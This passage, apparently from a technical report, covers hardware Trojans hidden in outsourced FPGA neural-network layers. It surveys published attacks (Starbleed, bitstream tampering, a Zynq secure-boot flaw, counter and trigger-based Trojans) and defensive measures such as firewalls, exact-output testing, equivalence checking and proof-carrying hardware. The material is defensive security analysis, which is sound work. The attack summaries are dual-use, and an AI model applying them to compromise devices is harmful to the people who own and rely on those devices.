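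If the layer needs its own connection to memory, the integrator can put a firewall on that connection to block addresses outside an assigned range. Jacob and colleagues designed a reusable wrapper that does this and describe it as easy to review. Gross and colleagues recommend it even on the newer chips. *Protection of heterogeneous architectures on FPGAs* (2016) proposes similar firewalls, and its threats include untrusted designs that snoop on the chip's internal buses. A simple address check would probably take less than 1% of the Zynq-7020's look-up tables. The firewall has to be in the integrator's part of the chip, since a supplier that delivers a full bitstream could leave it out.

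A partial bitstream also needs checking before it loads. It contains configuration data and the addresses where the chip should write that data, and a malicious bitstream could include addresses outside the reserved region. The integrator can compare every address with the region's limits on an ordinary computer, without using the device's resources.

The check should also reject designs that use the internal configuration port, which lets logic reconfigure the chip from inside. *Patching FPGAs* (Puschner, Becker and colleagues, 2024) cites a Trojan that uses this port to configure itself after an innocent-looking design has loaded. Even a bitstream that stays within its region could tap the integrator's wires if the design tools have routed them through that region, so the integrator should route sensitive signals elsewhere.

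Reserving a region for a layer wastes any resources there that the layer does not use, which can matter on a small chip. The one-bit photograph classifier from the FINN-Tro experiments already fills most of the Zynq-7020's block memory, so dividing the chip into fixed regions might leave one of them too small for its layer.

Checks for power-wasting circuits are less dependable. Chaudhuri and colleagues review tools that convert a bitstream to a netlist and look for loops, short circuits and signals with unusually many connections. Other tools use a neural network trained to recognise oscillators directly from the bitstream. Attackers have avoided loop checks by putting flip-flops or latches in their oscillators, by using encryption circuits to waste power, and by making both ports of a memory block write opposite values to the same address. Lomet and colleagues add that TDC sensors remain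 difficult to keep out. A convolutional layer may contain hundreds of highly active multipliers, so a rule against high activity would reject legitimate designs.

The integrator could monitor the voltage while the device runs. Judging by the sensor Etim and colleagues built, a monitor might use several percent of a small chip. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that voltage monitors may react too slowly to catch an attack that lasts only milliseconds.

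Separate boards with their own power supplies remove the shared voltage and memory, but they add the price and energy use of a second chip, and feature maps have to travel between them. The LeNet block's 1,120 values of 24 bits take about 0.3 milliseconds to send over a 100-megabit link, but one 112 × 112 × 128 feature map from VGG-16 takes about 0.13 seconds, even at eight bits per value. The integrator also has to treat the second board as a possible attacker on its network.

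For most small products, a checked region with a stream-only connection is probably the best compromise. A separate board makes more sense when the first layer handles images that the supplier must not see.

### What signatures and encryption prove

Neither a digital signature nor encryption shows what a bitstream's circuit does. A signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, and encryption hides the contents from anyone without the key. If the supplier built a Trojan into a layer, the file still has a valid signature and the chip loads it like any other.

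Encryption can also prevent inspection. If only the supplier and the chip have the key, the integrator cannot check the file's addresses or look for power-wasting circuits. The purchase contract should require an unencrypted bitstream and preferably the netlist. After checking the file, the integrator can encrypt and sign it with its own keys, so that its devices load only files it has approved. Chaudhuri and colleagues also point out that encrypted partial bitstreams do not use the checksum that detected their attack.

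### Tampering with a finished file

Signatures matter because an attacker can alter an honest supplier's bitstream without its source code. In *Insights into the Mind of a Trojan Designer*, Ender, Swierczynski and colleagues (2019) worked out how files for the older Xilinx Spartan-6 encode the chip's wiring, which took about 21.5 hours of computing, or 2.6 hours with parallel processing. They then devised a way to insert a Trojan into an encryption circuit protected by a self-test.

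Puschner and colleagues automated much of this work for the Xilinx 7-Series, whose logic the Zynq-7020 also uses. Their tools place a new circuit in unused parts of the chip, connect it to existing signals, and change only the necessary bits of the original file. In four tests on OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, they recorded internal signals, captured a secret key, changed individual processor instructions and replaced a whole sequence of them.

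Their method does not need the source code, but they used OpenTitan's public source to find the signals they wanted. An attacker facing an unknown neural network layer would first have to find the layer's outputs among thousands of unnamed elements, which could take much longer.

The attacker also needs a copy of the bitstream and a way to put the altered version on the device. Puschner and colleagues suggest that an attacker could intercept an update, read the memory chip that stores it, or go through a neighbouring microcontroller. Many AIoT devices are outdoors or in public places, where strangers can reach them.

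It can be easy to get a copy of a bitstream. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2024) found the bitstream for an FPGA in the iPhone 7 in the phone's publicly available firmware. The chip, a Lattice iCE40, has no bitstream encryption, which they say is sometimes the case with low-cost FPGAs. On chips that offer protection, the developer has to switch it on.

### Broken protections and what vendors changed

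*The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) reported Starbleed, a full break of the bitstream encryption on Xilinx's 7-Series. The attacker alters the encrypted file so that the chip decrypts a piece of it and leaves the result in a register that the attacker can read. According to the Horst Görtz Institute's *Critical Starbleed vulnerability in FPGA chips identified*, the flaw is in the silicon, so only replacing the chip removes it. All About Circuits reported that Moradi considered the same flaw highly unlikely in Xilinx's latest series.

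Ravi, Jati and Bhasin (2024), in *Achilles Heel in Secure Boot*, applied Starbleed to the Zynq-7000 and found a separate flaw in how it checks signatures. The boot program read the table of the device's software and bitstreams twice, checking the signature on the second copy but using the first. An attacker with physical access could supply a tampered table on the first read and a valid one on the second. The researchers did this by switching between two memory cards, but they describe the attack as not yet fully practical because they first had to make a small change to the boot program. Xilinx corrected the program in March 2022. Device makers include it in their own boot images, so products with the old version need an update from their maker.

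AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) warns that attackers can load arbitrary bitstreams on these newer chips if the device checks signatures but does not enforce encryption. The fix is a permanent fuse setting that makes the chip accept only encrypted files, which prevents attackers from getting around the signature check. AMD says the key needs no special handling if the design itself is not confidential.

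A method published this year recovers 7-Series configuration data with light. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) confirms that an attacker who opens the device could read parts of an encrypted design this way. AMD considers such attacks outside the threat model for these chips and recommends good physical security, which is hard to provide for devices such as doorbells.

An integrator using a Zynq-7020 should sign its bitstreams and use the corrected boot program to make tampering harder, but it should assume that a skilled attacker can still read an encrypted layer. The attacker would learn nothing about the layer that its supplier did not already know.

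### Wrong numbers from a contained layer

Containment does not ensure that the layer's results are correct. Suppose the supplier's circuit is on its own board, receives only feature maps, and comes from a file that the integrator checked and signed. FeSHI can still set most of a feature map to zero, and SoWaF can still apply filters in the wrong order, because both attacks use only data that the layer needs. The in-house last layer then computes a wrong answer from these feature maps. To detect the error, the integrator has to check the layer's outputs, either before accepting the layer or while the device runs.

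## Testing a delivered layer before accepting it

Before accepting a delivered layer, the integrator can send feature maps through it and compare every output value with the reference model's. If all the values match, the final answer is correct too, because the integrator built and trusts the layers that follow. The test needs no labels, since the reference model gives the correct output for any image. It does not detect a circuit that copies data from memory, so the integrator has to prevent such copying by limiting the layer's connections.

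### The 2L-3W procedure

2L-3W stands for two levels and three ways. At the first level, Odetola, Groves and Hasan ran 1,000 correctly classified digits through LeNet in software and recorded the smallest and largest value at every position in every layer. At the second level, they ran new images through the software model, a simulation of the C++ design and the finished circuit on a PYNQ-Z1 board. Each version wrote the output of every layer to a file, and a script compared the files value by value. For LeNet, the script compared 3,456 values after the first convolution, 864 after pooling and 1,024 after the second convolution.

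The script reduces each comparison to a similarity score, which simplifies to

S = (1/n) Σ min(|a|, |b|) / max(|a|, |b|)

where a is the software's value, b is the chip's and n is the number of values in the layer. With 32-bit numbers on both sides, LeNet's layers scored between 0.97 and almost 1. With 8-bit weights and 24-bit feature maps they scored only 0.65 to 0.84, although the classifications of 100 images stayed the same.

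The score is too insensitive for a security test. A clean second convolutional layer scored 0.74 with the shorter numbers. If a Trojan set a tenth of that layer's values to zero, the score would fall to about 0.67, still within the range of clean layers. The formula also ignores signs, so a layer that returned every value with the wrong sign would score a perfect 1.

Every value the paper lists for the second convolutional layer is 0.612 lower on the chip than in the software, even with 32-bit numbers. A constant difference looks more like a mistake in a bias than like rounding. The layer still scored 0.98, so the score does not reveal this error. An integrator should keep the value-by-value comparison and drop the score.

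A buyer of a bitstream also has only two of the three versions. The third, the simulation of the C++ design, would have to come from the supplier, and a dishonest supplier could send a clean one.

### Removing the rounding differences

The integrator needs no tolerance if the reference model uses exactly the same arithmetic as the circuit. *CGRA4ML* (2024), a tool that generates accelerators from trained networks, uses a reference with the circuit's number format, scale factors, rounding, and rule for values too large for the format. It aims to match every bit of every layer's output, both in simulation and on the FPGA. A correct layer then has only one possible output for each input, so a single wrong bit is a reason to reject it.

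Getting a software model to match the hardware exactly can take some work. *Real-time graph neural networks on FPGAs for the Belle II electromagnetic calorimeter* (2026) describes a network for a particle physics experiment whose software model at first disagreed with the hardware. The developers moved a scaling step and widened some intermediate values to get a C++ simulation that matches the hardware bit for bit. They also found that changing one bit of a 16-bit input could substantially alter the network's predictions, so a test that allows even small differences can miss an important error.

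Other recent projects compare less. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (Mali, 2026) describes a small FPGA circuit that detects zebra crossings. In simulation, every value of every feature map matched an integer model on all 639 test images, but on the board Mali compared only the final score and decision. *Hybrid neural denoising for resource-efficient near- and sub-threshold radio triggering* (2026) reports a 99.5% correlation between the reference and the simulated hardware on an example signal. *A Time-Multiplexed Spiking Neural Network Accelerator with Pipelined Readout for FPGA Inference* (2026) checks only the predicted labels of 1,000 digits. These checks are reasonable for developers looking for their own mistakes, but they would be weak evidence about someone else's circuit.

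To use exact comparison, the integrator has to choose the number format and write it into the contract before outsourcing the layer. Existing tools can help with the reference model. According to FINN's *Functional Verification*, FINN can run a network one layer at a time in Python, C++ or simulated hardware and record the data that passes between layers.

### Why final accuracy is a weaker test

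Suppose a FeSHI Trojan triggers on 0.5% of images and sets 38% of the values in LeNet's second convolutional layer to zero, which lowers accuracy on those images by 10%. In a test of 10,000 digits, it triggers 50 times and causes about five extra errors. A clean LeNet makes about 100 errors on such a test, and that number varies by about ten between sets of images, so the accuracy figure would not reveal the Trojan. Comparing the layer's output value by value with the correct output would reveal hundreds of wrong values in each of 50 feature maps.

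Comparing the predicted label for each image with the software's is better than comparing overall accuracy, but in this example it would miss nine firings in ten. Some faults would pass any accuracy test. When Mohammed and colleagues increased every weight in this layer by 40%, LeNet's accuracy did not change, although almost every value the layer produced must have been wrong.

### How many tests are enough

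If a trigger fires on a share p of inputs, one random input misses it with probability 1 − p, and k independent inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ

To be 95% sure of seeing at least one firing, the integrator must run at least k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) tests, where p is the probability of a firing in each test. For small p, that is about 3/p tests. Being 99.9% sure takes about 2.3 times as many.

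The table applies the formula to the firing rates measured for FeSHI and SoWaF. The times are for the clean LeNet designs in the two papers, and are about 6 and 6.8 milliseconds per image. An outsourced block alone would usually be faster.

| Trigger | Share of images | Tests needed for 95% | Time on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeSHI, layer-wise | 5% to 10% | 59 to 29 | Under 0.4 seconds |
| FeSHI, channel-wise | 2% to 7.5% | 149 to 39 | Under 0.9 seconds |
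| FeSHI, index-wise | 0% to 2.5% | 119 or more | 0.7 seconds or more |
| SoWaF | 2.5% to 4.5% | 119 to 66 | Under 0.9 seconds |
| One image in 1,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 | 18 seconds |
| One image in a million | 0.0001% | About 3 million | 5 hours |

Only the index-wise version is uncertain, because some sets of 200 images did not trigger it at all. But if another of the five sets triggered it five times, its average trigger rate over all 1,000 images was at least 0.5%, and 598 tests would be enough. A careful integrator would therefore catch every version of FeSHI and SoWaF, as published, within a few seconds of testing. Both papers describe their attacks as hard to detect because they fire at random, but random firing does not hide them from a tester who compares every value.

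The test images should be ones the supplier has never seen. Odetola and colleagues let their trigger fire up to 25 times in the validation samples, so replaying those samples might expose it, but a more careful attacker would trigger on a range of values that never occurs in them.

Finding enough different images may be harder than finding the time to run them. MNIST has 70,000 digits, including the training images, which can also be used for this test. Running all of them through LeNet takes about seven minutes. If none of them sets off the trigger, the tester can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than one image in 23,000. By the same calculation, Mali's 639 images could only rule out triggers that fire on more than about 0.5% of inputs.

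An integrator can record more images with the product's own camera, but successive video frames are nearly identical and should not count as separate tests. The formula holds only if the test images resemble those the device will see, so the recordings also need to cover night, rain, glare and other unusual conditions.

A trigger rare enough to go undetected in this test does little damage if it fires at random. Suppose one image in a million sets off the Trojan in a camera that reads 20,000 number plates a day. The Trojan would cause about one misreading every 50 days, while an ordinary error rate of 1% would cause 200 a day. To pass a long test and still do serious harm, an attacker needs a trigger that someone can set off deliberately, or one that does not depend on the images.

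### Triggers that a random test misses

HAMLOCK's trigger is a small square that someone can deliberately put in an image. Ordinary test images do not contain it, so running more of them hardly helps a tester who does not know what to look for. Even a trigger that responds to 32 particular bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, would take about 13 billion random tests to find, or more than two years on the LeNet board.

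A counter-based trigger fires after a set number of images, whatever they show. Running five images without a reset would expose the one that Ahmed and colleagues built, but each extra bit in the counter doubles the length of the test. At 6 milliseconds per image, a 24-bit counter takes 28 hours to finish and a 32-bit counter takes 298 days. The digit classifier that Ahmed and colleagues used is faster, at 737,655 images a second, and would finish a 32-bit count in about 97 minutes.

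The integrator should therefore test the layer in one long run, without resetting it between images. The length of that run can also be used to protect devices in the field. *System and methods for silencing hardware backdoors*, a patent in the RPX database, describes cutting a circuit's power on a timer shorter than the test period, so that a backdoor's counter never reaches its trigger. If a layer passes an hour-long test, a device could reload it at least once an hour.

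The layer must also be reloaded before it has processed as many images as the test used, which for LeNet would be about 600,000. This works only if reloading clears everything the layer has stored. A circuit that can write to main memory could save its image count there.

In *Bomberman*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues look for "ticking timebomb" Trojans while the circuit is still a design. They say that detecting this one class of Trojan forces attackers to build larger ones, which other methods can find. An integrator that buys source code could use such a tool, but a bitstream provides much less information for it to analyze.

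### Circuits that can recognise a test

A malicious layer could behave correctly whenever it detects test conditions. Mali's test images, for example, reach the FPGA over a serial link and go into their own memory bank, while live frames come from the camera. A hidden circuit with access to a signal showing the image source could tell them apart. The 2L-3W design has an extra connection for reading each layer's output. A finished product would probably leave it out, so the tested bitstream would differ from the one that ships.

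The integrator can remove most of the clues that reveal a test by testing the exact file it will ship, in the real device, with feature maps from its own first layer. The images should arrive with the same pauses as in normal use, because a test that sends them back to back is easy to recognise. *CGRA4ML* randomly interrupts data transfers during simulation to imitate a busy memory connection. This is done to find ordinary bugs, but the same method would expose the layer to more realistic timing. A Trojan could still wait for a date, a temperature or a number of restarts that the test never includes.

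### Extreme values and rare combinations

Odetola and colleagues suggest testing a layer with outliers, since FeSHI fires on rare, extreme values. The integrator knows the weights, so it can calculate an input that gives a chosen output. If the patch of input under a filter is s times the filter's own weights, the output is

F = b + s · Σ W²

For example, the filter with weights 1, 0, −1 and 2 has a sum of squares of 6. If the input is the weights multiplied by s and there is no bias, the output is 6s, so an output of 600 requires s = 100 and an input of 100, 0, −100 and 200. If the layer's inputs cannot be negative, the tester can leave out the negative weight and use 120, 0, 0 and 240. The tester can cover the whole output range by changing s in small steps. The trigger range in the Input Interception Attack, from 1,833 to 1,943, is 110 units wide, so raising the output in steps of 100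 would always reach it.

The dynamic version of FeSHI, which switches among five ranges, makes the test slightly longer. If the circuit picks each range equally often, an extreme value has a one in five chance of arriving when the matching range is active. The integrator can repeat the value with different numbers elsewhere in the feature map, and 14 repetitions give a 95% chance of triggering the Trojan.

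The method is harder to apply to a block with several layers, because the integrator controls only the inputs to the first. The integrator can use the reference model to search for suitable inputs, but some inner values may be hard to reach, which is a reason to outsource small blocks. Extreme inputs can also overflow the number format, and an untampered layer may then fail the test if the contract does not specify how to handle overflow.

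Circuit testers have studied rare triggers for much longer than neural network researchers have. In *MERO*'s example, a benchmark circuit of only 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers that depend on up to four internal signals, so the paper proposes a statistical method instead of testing each one. The same count for a LeNet design with about 39,000 look-up tables gives roughly 10¹⁷ triggers. Such methods also require a netlist to identify which internal signals are rarely active.

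Combinatorial testing needs access only to the layer's inputs and outputs. The tester chooses inputs that together contain every combination of values for every small group of input bits. Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos (*Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*) studied how efficiently such tests activate hidden logic. A related method by Kampel, Kitsos and Simos also locates the trigger in cryptographic circuits (summarised by SBA Research, 2022).

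The method is unreliable for triggers that depend on too many inputs, a limit that a poster from SBA Research calls the "undetectability level". The second block of LeNet takes 864 eight-bit values, or 6,912 bits. By a standard probability estimate, about 17,500 random inputs have a 95% chance of containing every combination of values for every group of eight bits. Running them takes under two minutes on the LeNet board. Groups of 16 bits require about 8 million inputs for the same chance.

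This test would find a trigger on a few input bits, but FeSHI's trigger depends on a sum over a whole patch of input, 150 values in this layer. Extreme-value tests are much better suited to finding it, and an integrator has time to run both kinds of test.

*On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes how to create test inputs for neural networks bought from other firms. The inputs use as many of the network's parameters as possible, so that a change in any of those parameters affects the output. The method is useful for finding altered weights but was not designed to find hidden triggers. It also relies on the vendor to provide the tests, which makes no sense if the vendor is the suspect.

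### Giving the supplier unrelated validation data

Odetola and colleagues propose defending against dynamic FeSHI by giving the supplier validation feature maps unrelated to the real data. The supplier would then build a trigger for values that may never occur in use. An honest supplier can still check its circuit, because the correct output for any input can be computed from the weights. *CGRA4ML* already tests its designs with random inputs.

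They describe the unrelated data as having almost no correlation with the real data, but the data also need a different range. If the integrator shuffled the positions of the values in its real feature maps, the correlation would be close to zero, but the supplier could still calculate the mean and standard deviation of the layer's inputs from the shuffled values.

If the values the supplier sees are half as spread out as the real ones, its three-sigma limit falls at about 1.5 real standard deviations. About 13% of Gaussian values lie beyond that, so a layer-wise trigger covering those values would fire on practically every real image and fail the first test. If the supplier's values are twice as spread out as the real ones, the limit falls at six real standard deviations, and the trigger would almost never fire. Either result is good for the integrator, as long as it tests the layer with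 real data before accepting it.

The supplier can still learn a lot without real samples. It has the weights and biases, and it needs the scale factors to build the circuit. An 8-bit format has only 256 levels, so the supplier can estimate from the scale factor roughly how large the integrator expects the values to be. In a one-bit network, training usually sets the thresholds near the typical sums, so the supplier can estimate the normal level of the sums from the thresholds. A supplier that recognises LeNet from the layer shapes can train its own copy and measure the ranges. A Trojan could also measure the real values once the device is in use, and a Trojan triggered by a counter does not need them.

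Odetola and colleagues did not test the defence and say only that it would "possibly" work. It is worth using because it takes little effort and also keeps the integrator's images private, but a supplier can probably find the ranges another way.

### Comparing size, speed and power with a clean design

A Trojan needs extra logic, so an integrator could look for one by comparing the delivered layer with a clean version of the same design, but it usually has no clean version because it outsourced the layer to avoid building one. It could generate one with hls4ml, but two Trojan-free designs of the same network may have little in common. For example, CGRA4ML shares one array of processing elements among all layers, whereas hls4ml builds separate hardware for each. The clean LeNets in the FeSHI and SoWaF papers differ in the number of look-up tables by far more than either Trojan adds.

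Speed and power are no better as evidence of tampering. One of the FeSHI designs takes 4.5% fewer clock cycles than the clean LeNet, so a buyer checking for added delay would have missed it. The Trojans in LeNet raised estimated power by at most 8 milliwatts out of about 1.5 watts, and those of Ahmed and colleagues changed it by no more than 9 milliwatts. Such figures are often only estimates, and Mali notes that AMD's design tool rates its power estimate for the zebra-crossing circuit as low confidence.

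Timing is more useful when the integrator compares runs of the same layer on different inputs. The zebra-crossing circuit takes exactly 2,269,477 clock ticks for every image, which Mali calculates from the layer sizes alone. An integrator could require a fixed count like this in the contract and measure it for every test input. This check would reveal a payload that needs extra ticks when it fires, but not one that works in parallel with the normal calculation.

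## Inspecting the bitstream for hidden logic

Testing cannot reveal a trigger that it never activates, such as HAMLOCK's square or a counter that takes months to fill. The trigger's logic must still be in the bitstream, so an integrator may be able to find it there. The integrator can convert the bitstream back into a netlist and compare that with a trusted design, ask the supplier to prove that the circuit is correct, or use a machine learning model to look for signs of a Trojan in the raw bytes. All three methods require an unencrypted bitstream.

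### Recovering a netlist

Open-source projects have worked out several undocumented bitstream formats. The table shows what was available when *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance* (Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders, 2021) tested whether a recovered netlist can show that a bitstream contains no hidden logic.

| Chip family | Open tools | What they offered in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice iCE40 (small, low-cost chips) | Project IceStorm | Conversion from bitstream to netlist |
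| Xilinx 7-Series | Project X-Ray, fasm2bels | Documentation of the format and a new conversion tool |
| Xilinx UltraScale and UltraScale+ | Project U-Ray | Documentation in progress |

Free software can recover a netlist from a Zynq-7020 bitstream because the chip uses 7-Series logic. An integrator that wants to inspect the bitstreams it buys should check that such tools exist before choosing a chip.

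If the integrator also has the file that assigns signals to the chip's pins, the tools can restore the names of the inputs and outputs in the recovered netlist, but no other signal names.

### Comparing the netlist with a trusted design

An equivalence checker tries to prove that two versions of a circuit behave identically. It pairs the registers, inputs and outputs of one version with those of the other, then checks whether the logic between the paired points calculates the same function in both. If all the logic matches, the circuits give the same outputs for every possible input, including inputs that no tester would think to try.

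The main difficulty in comparing a bitstream with its source code is that design tools make harmless changes. Cahill and colleagues compiled a simple 32-bit counter that blinks a light. The design tool removed one unneeded flip-flop, and the equivalence checker reported that the result did not match the source. They also ran a larger set of designs through Lattice's standard tools, converted the bitstreams back to netlists and compared these with the source code. The checker recognised only 12% of the designs as equivalent.

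The researchers then used Yosys, an open-source tool, to turn the source code into an optimised netlist, which became the trusted version. This left Lattice's tools less to change. They also replaced the checker with one made for FPGAs, which tolerates more of the usual optimisations. After both changes, all the designs matched.

The tampering test used 17 designs, each altered in 20 ways. The alterations changed bits in look-up tables, swapped the sources of two wires, or connected an internal signal to an extra output. The checker caught every change that affected what the circuit did. Two simpler comparisons, tried on Xilinx chips, check one purchased block inside a larger design.

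| Comparison | Trusted version | Extra chip area | Tampered designs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | A block that its supplier has already placed and routed | 4.7% more slices (groups of look-up tables and flip-flops) | All |
| Functional | A netlist of the block | 2.8% more slices | All 106 |
| Whole bitstream | A netlist that Yosys made from the source | 15% to 17% more look-up tables | All that changed the circuit's function |

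The physical and functional comparisons rely on the design tool's report of what it built, so a corrupted tool could report a clean circuit. They also miss later changes to the bitstream. Only comparing the whole bitstream covers both cases, but it needs the most space. The clean LeNet in the FeSHI experiments fills 74% of the Zynq-7020's look-up tables, and a 15% increase would take it to 85%.

Checking time also limits this method. The largest of the 17 designs had about 4,000 look-up tables, a tenth as many as that LeNet. Checking an unmodified design took between 3 seconds and about 5 minutes. For tampered designs, the average time varied by design and reached 5 hours, and a few checks had not finished after more than a week. Tampered designs probably take longer because the checker has to rule out every possible pairing of registers before it can report a mismatch. An integrator should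 therefore treat an unusually long check as a warning, although a large unmodified design could also cause one.

### When the supplier sends only a bitstream

Cahill and colleagues assume that a trusted party wrote and examined the source design. Their method shows that the bitstream matches this design, not that the design is free of Trojans. If a supplier puts a FeSHI trigger in its own source code and compiles it faithfully, the bitstream will match the source and pass the check.

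If the supplier sends no source, the integrator has no hardware design to compare the netlist with. Its reference model is software and has no registers to pair with those of the circuit. Generating its own circuit with hls4ml would not help much, because an equivalence checker works far better on two versions of one design than on two independent designs for the same job.

An integrator that receives the source can usually compile the bitstream itself, which is simpler than checking the supplier's. Equivalence checking is then useful against corrupted design tools and tampering with the finished file.

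When the source code is in C++, translating it into hardware can also introduce errors. Herklotz Grave's (2024) doctoral thesis reports that Xilinx's Vivado HLS tool produced incorrect hardware from 1.2% of randomly generated C programs. A mismatch between the C++ and the circuit may therefore be an ordinary bug. The thesis presents Vericert, a translation tool with a computer-checked proof that the hardware it generates behaves like the input program. With such a tool, an integrator could review the C++ and trust its translation to register-transfer code, but would still have to check the later steps.

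Without a trusted design, someone has to read the recovered netlist and work out what each part is for. The repetition in a convolutional layer makes this a little easier. LeNet's second layer applies 16 filters in the same way, so logic that appears only once deserves attention. But a Trojan's counters and comparators would look much like those in a Trojan-free layer, which uses counters to track positions in the feature map and comparators to find the largest value during pooling.

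The Trojans are small compared with the layers they hide in. An AI model could probably sort through much of the logic, but published tests of this on a neural network layer's netlist are hard to find. For now, a buyer that receives only a bitstream will probably need a specialist to inspect it, and finding nothing would not prove that the layer is clean.

### Proof-carrying hardware

Another approach is for the supplier to send a proof that the bitstream is safe, which the buyer then checks. Drzevitzky's doctoral thesis, *Proof-Carrying Hardware* (2012), adapted this idea from software. Checking a proof may take seconds even when finding it takes hours. The buyer does not have to trust the supplier, because a false proof fails the check.

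A half adder, one of the smallest useful circuits, shows how this works. It adds two bits, X and Y, and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. The sum is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and the carry is 1 when both are.

1. The buyer writes a specification that defines both outputs and sends it to the supplier.
2. The supplier builds the circuit and generates the bitstream. Suppose it calculates the sum as "X and not Y, or Y and not X", which uses different logic gates from the specification.
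3. The supplier extracts the logic from its own bitstream and combines it with the specification in a checking circuit called a miter. The miter gives both versions the same inputs, compares their outputs, and outputs 1 if any of them differ.
4. The supplier proves that no input can make the miter output 1, and sends the proof with the bitstream.
5. The buyer extracts the logic from the file it has received, builds the miter again from its own copy of the specification, and confirms that this is the miter in the proof.
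6. The buyer checks each step of the proof and loads the bitstream only if all of them are valid.

The proof for the sum bit works roughly as follows. Suppose the specification and the supplier's circuit give different outputs. If the specification gives 1, then exactly one input is 1, so either "X and not Y" or "Y and not X" is true, and the supplier's circuit also gives 1. If the specification gives 0, the inputs are equal, both terms are false, and the supplier's circuit also gives 0. Both cases contradict the assumption, so the outputs cannot differ.

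The real proof breaks this into tiny steps that a program can check. Each step combines two statements into a third. For example, "A or B" and "not A, or C" together imply "B or C". The proof ends when the steps reach a contradiction.

If the supplier adds hidden logic that sets the sum to 0 when X is 1 and Y is 0, that input makes the miter output 1, so no valid proof exists. If the supplier sends the proof for the clean circuit instead, the buyer's miter will not match the one in the proof. Tampering during delivery fails for the same reasons.

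With two one-bit inputs, the buyer could try all four combinations. The second block of LeNet has 6,912 input bits, which is too many to try every combination. A proof covers all of them, including those that contain a HAMLOCK pattern or a FeSHI trigger value.

### What the proofs cost

The method depends on checking being much faster than proving, which Drzevitzky's measurements show only for some circuits. Her times cover the whole process on each side, including the supplier's work in building the circuit. Isenberg and Wehrheim (2014), in *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3*, used a different kind of proof and timed only the proving and checking, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable.

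| Circuit | Source | Supplier's time | Buyer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit adder and subtractor | Drzevitzky | 42 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 8-bit multiplier | Drzevitzky | 30 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| 10-bit multiplier | Drzevitzky | 302 seconds | 193 seconds |
| 16-bit multiplier | Drzevitzky | Ran out of memory after about an hour | Not reached |
| 32-bit sequential multiplier | Isenberg and Wehrheim | 55 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
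| 128-bit sequential multiplier | Isenberg and Wehrheim | 20.5 hours | 0.17 seconds |

Drzevitzky's results for multipliers are discouraging for neural networks, which consist mostly of multiplications. Adding two bits to the multiplier made the buyer's check about 17 times slower. If that trend continued, checking a 16-bit multiplier would take more than a week. For the 10-bit multiplier, the buyer's checking program also needed more memory than the supplier's proving program, 653 megabytes against 375. The computer had only 4 gigabytes of memory and the software is from 2012, so a supplier could handle larger multipliers today, but growth this fast would soon exceed the capacity of a faster computer too.

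Isenberg and Wehrheim's method suits circuits that store values from one clock tick to the next. The proof is a statement about the stored values. The buyer checks that the statement is true when the circuit starts, that if it is true at one tick it is also true at the next, and that the outputs are correct whenever it is true. Together these checks cover any length of operation. The proofs took up less than 1.5 kilobytes, compared with up to 700 megabytes for the earlier method.

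Requiring a proof from the supplier is a strong defence against counters. In the FINN-Tro digit reader, the count eventually reaches five and the scores change, so no statement can pass all three checks. The same holds for a counter that takes too long to finish during any test. The buyer does not have to wait for the counter to finish or know that it exists, because the supplier cannot produce a valid proof.

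Drzevitzky's version is much weaker for circuits with stored values, because she proved only that the two circuits match for the first 1,000 clock cycles. A clean LeNet takes 596,086 cycles to process one image, so such a proof would cover about 0.2% of the first image and could not rule out a counter that acts on the fifth.

A sequential multiplier typically reuses a small circuit over many ticks, while Drzevitzky's multipliers calculate the whole result in one step. The sequential multipliers in the table therefore do not show that multiplication has become easy to verify. Isenberg and Wehrheim also warn that checking slows down as the logic between ticks becomes more complex. Some of their other benchmark circuits took up to 22.5 seconds to check.

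### Proving a neural network layer

Nobody appears to have published a proof-carrying bitstream for a convolutional layer. Size is one obstacle. In LeNet's second convolutional layer, each of the 1,024 outputs is the sum of 150 products. With the 8-bit weights and 24-bit feature maps of the *2L-3W* design, each multiplication has 32 input bits, as many as the 16-bit multiplier that Drzevitzky's tools could not handle.

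Some designs should be easier to verify. If the specification and the circuit use the chip's ready-made multiplier blocks in the same way, the prover can treat each block as a unit. If the weights are fixed in the logic, each multiplication is by a known number and reduces to a few additions. One-bit networks like those FINN builds need no multipliers, so they are probably the best place to start.

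The specification may be a bigger obstacle than the proof. In Drzevitzky's prototype, the specification describes the complete circuit, so an integrator that outsourced a layer because it could not design one would have to write such a description itself. It could write a simple, slow design unsuitable for the product, but the supplier would then have to prove that a fast, highly parallel circuit matches it, which is much harder than comparing two similar circuits. Drzevitzky also points out that a proof is only as strong as the specification, so anything the integrator forgets to specify remains unprotected.

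The supplier could instead prove a narrower property. Isenberg and Wehrheim's method works for any property that a checking circuit can monitor, and a useful one for an outsourced layer would be that its output depends only on the current feature map. The buyer could express this by connecting two copies of the delivered layer to a miter. The copies first receive different feature maps and then the same one, for which their outputs must be equal.

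This proof compares identical copies of the layer, so it needs no reference design and should be easier. It would rule out triggers that depend on counters or anything else the layer remembers from earlier images. It would not rule out FeSHI, whose trigger depends on the current feature map, but extreme-value tests are good at finding that trigger. Neither Drzevitzky nor Isenberg and Wehrheim tried this on a neural network, so the effort it would take is unknown.

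This approach does not suit some threats. Drzevitzky gives the example of short circuits, where checking the supplier's claim would take the buyer as much work as searching the design. Proofs about a circuit's logic also do not cover its power use, so a layer with a valid proof could still contain ring oscillators that disturb its neighbours, or a sensor that measures them, if these do not affect the outputs in the specification.

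### Trojans that evade the proofs

In 2016, Krieg, Wolf and Jantsch published a Trojan called the malicious look-up table. Corrupted design tools insert it at one stage and activate it only when they write the bitstream. The source code and the netlist behave correctly until then, so an integrator could review both, find nothing, and still end up with an infected chip.

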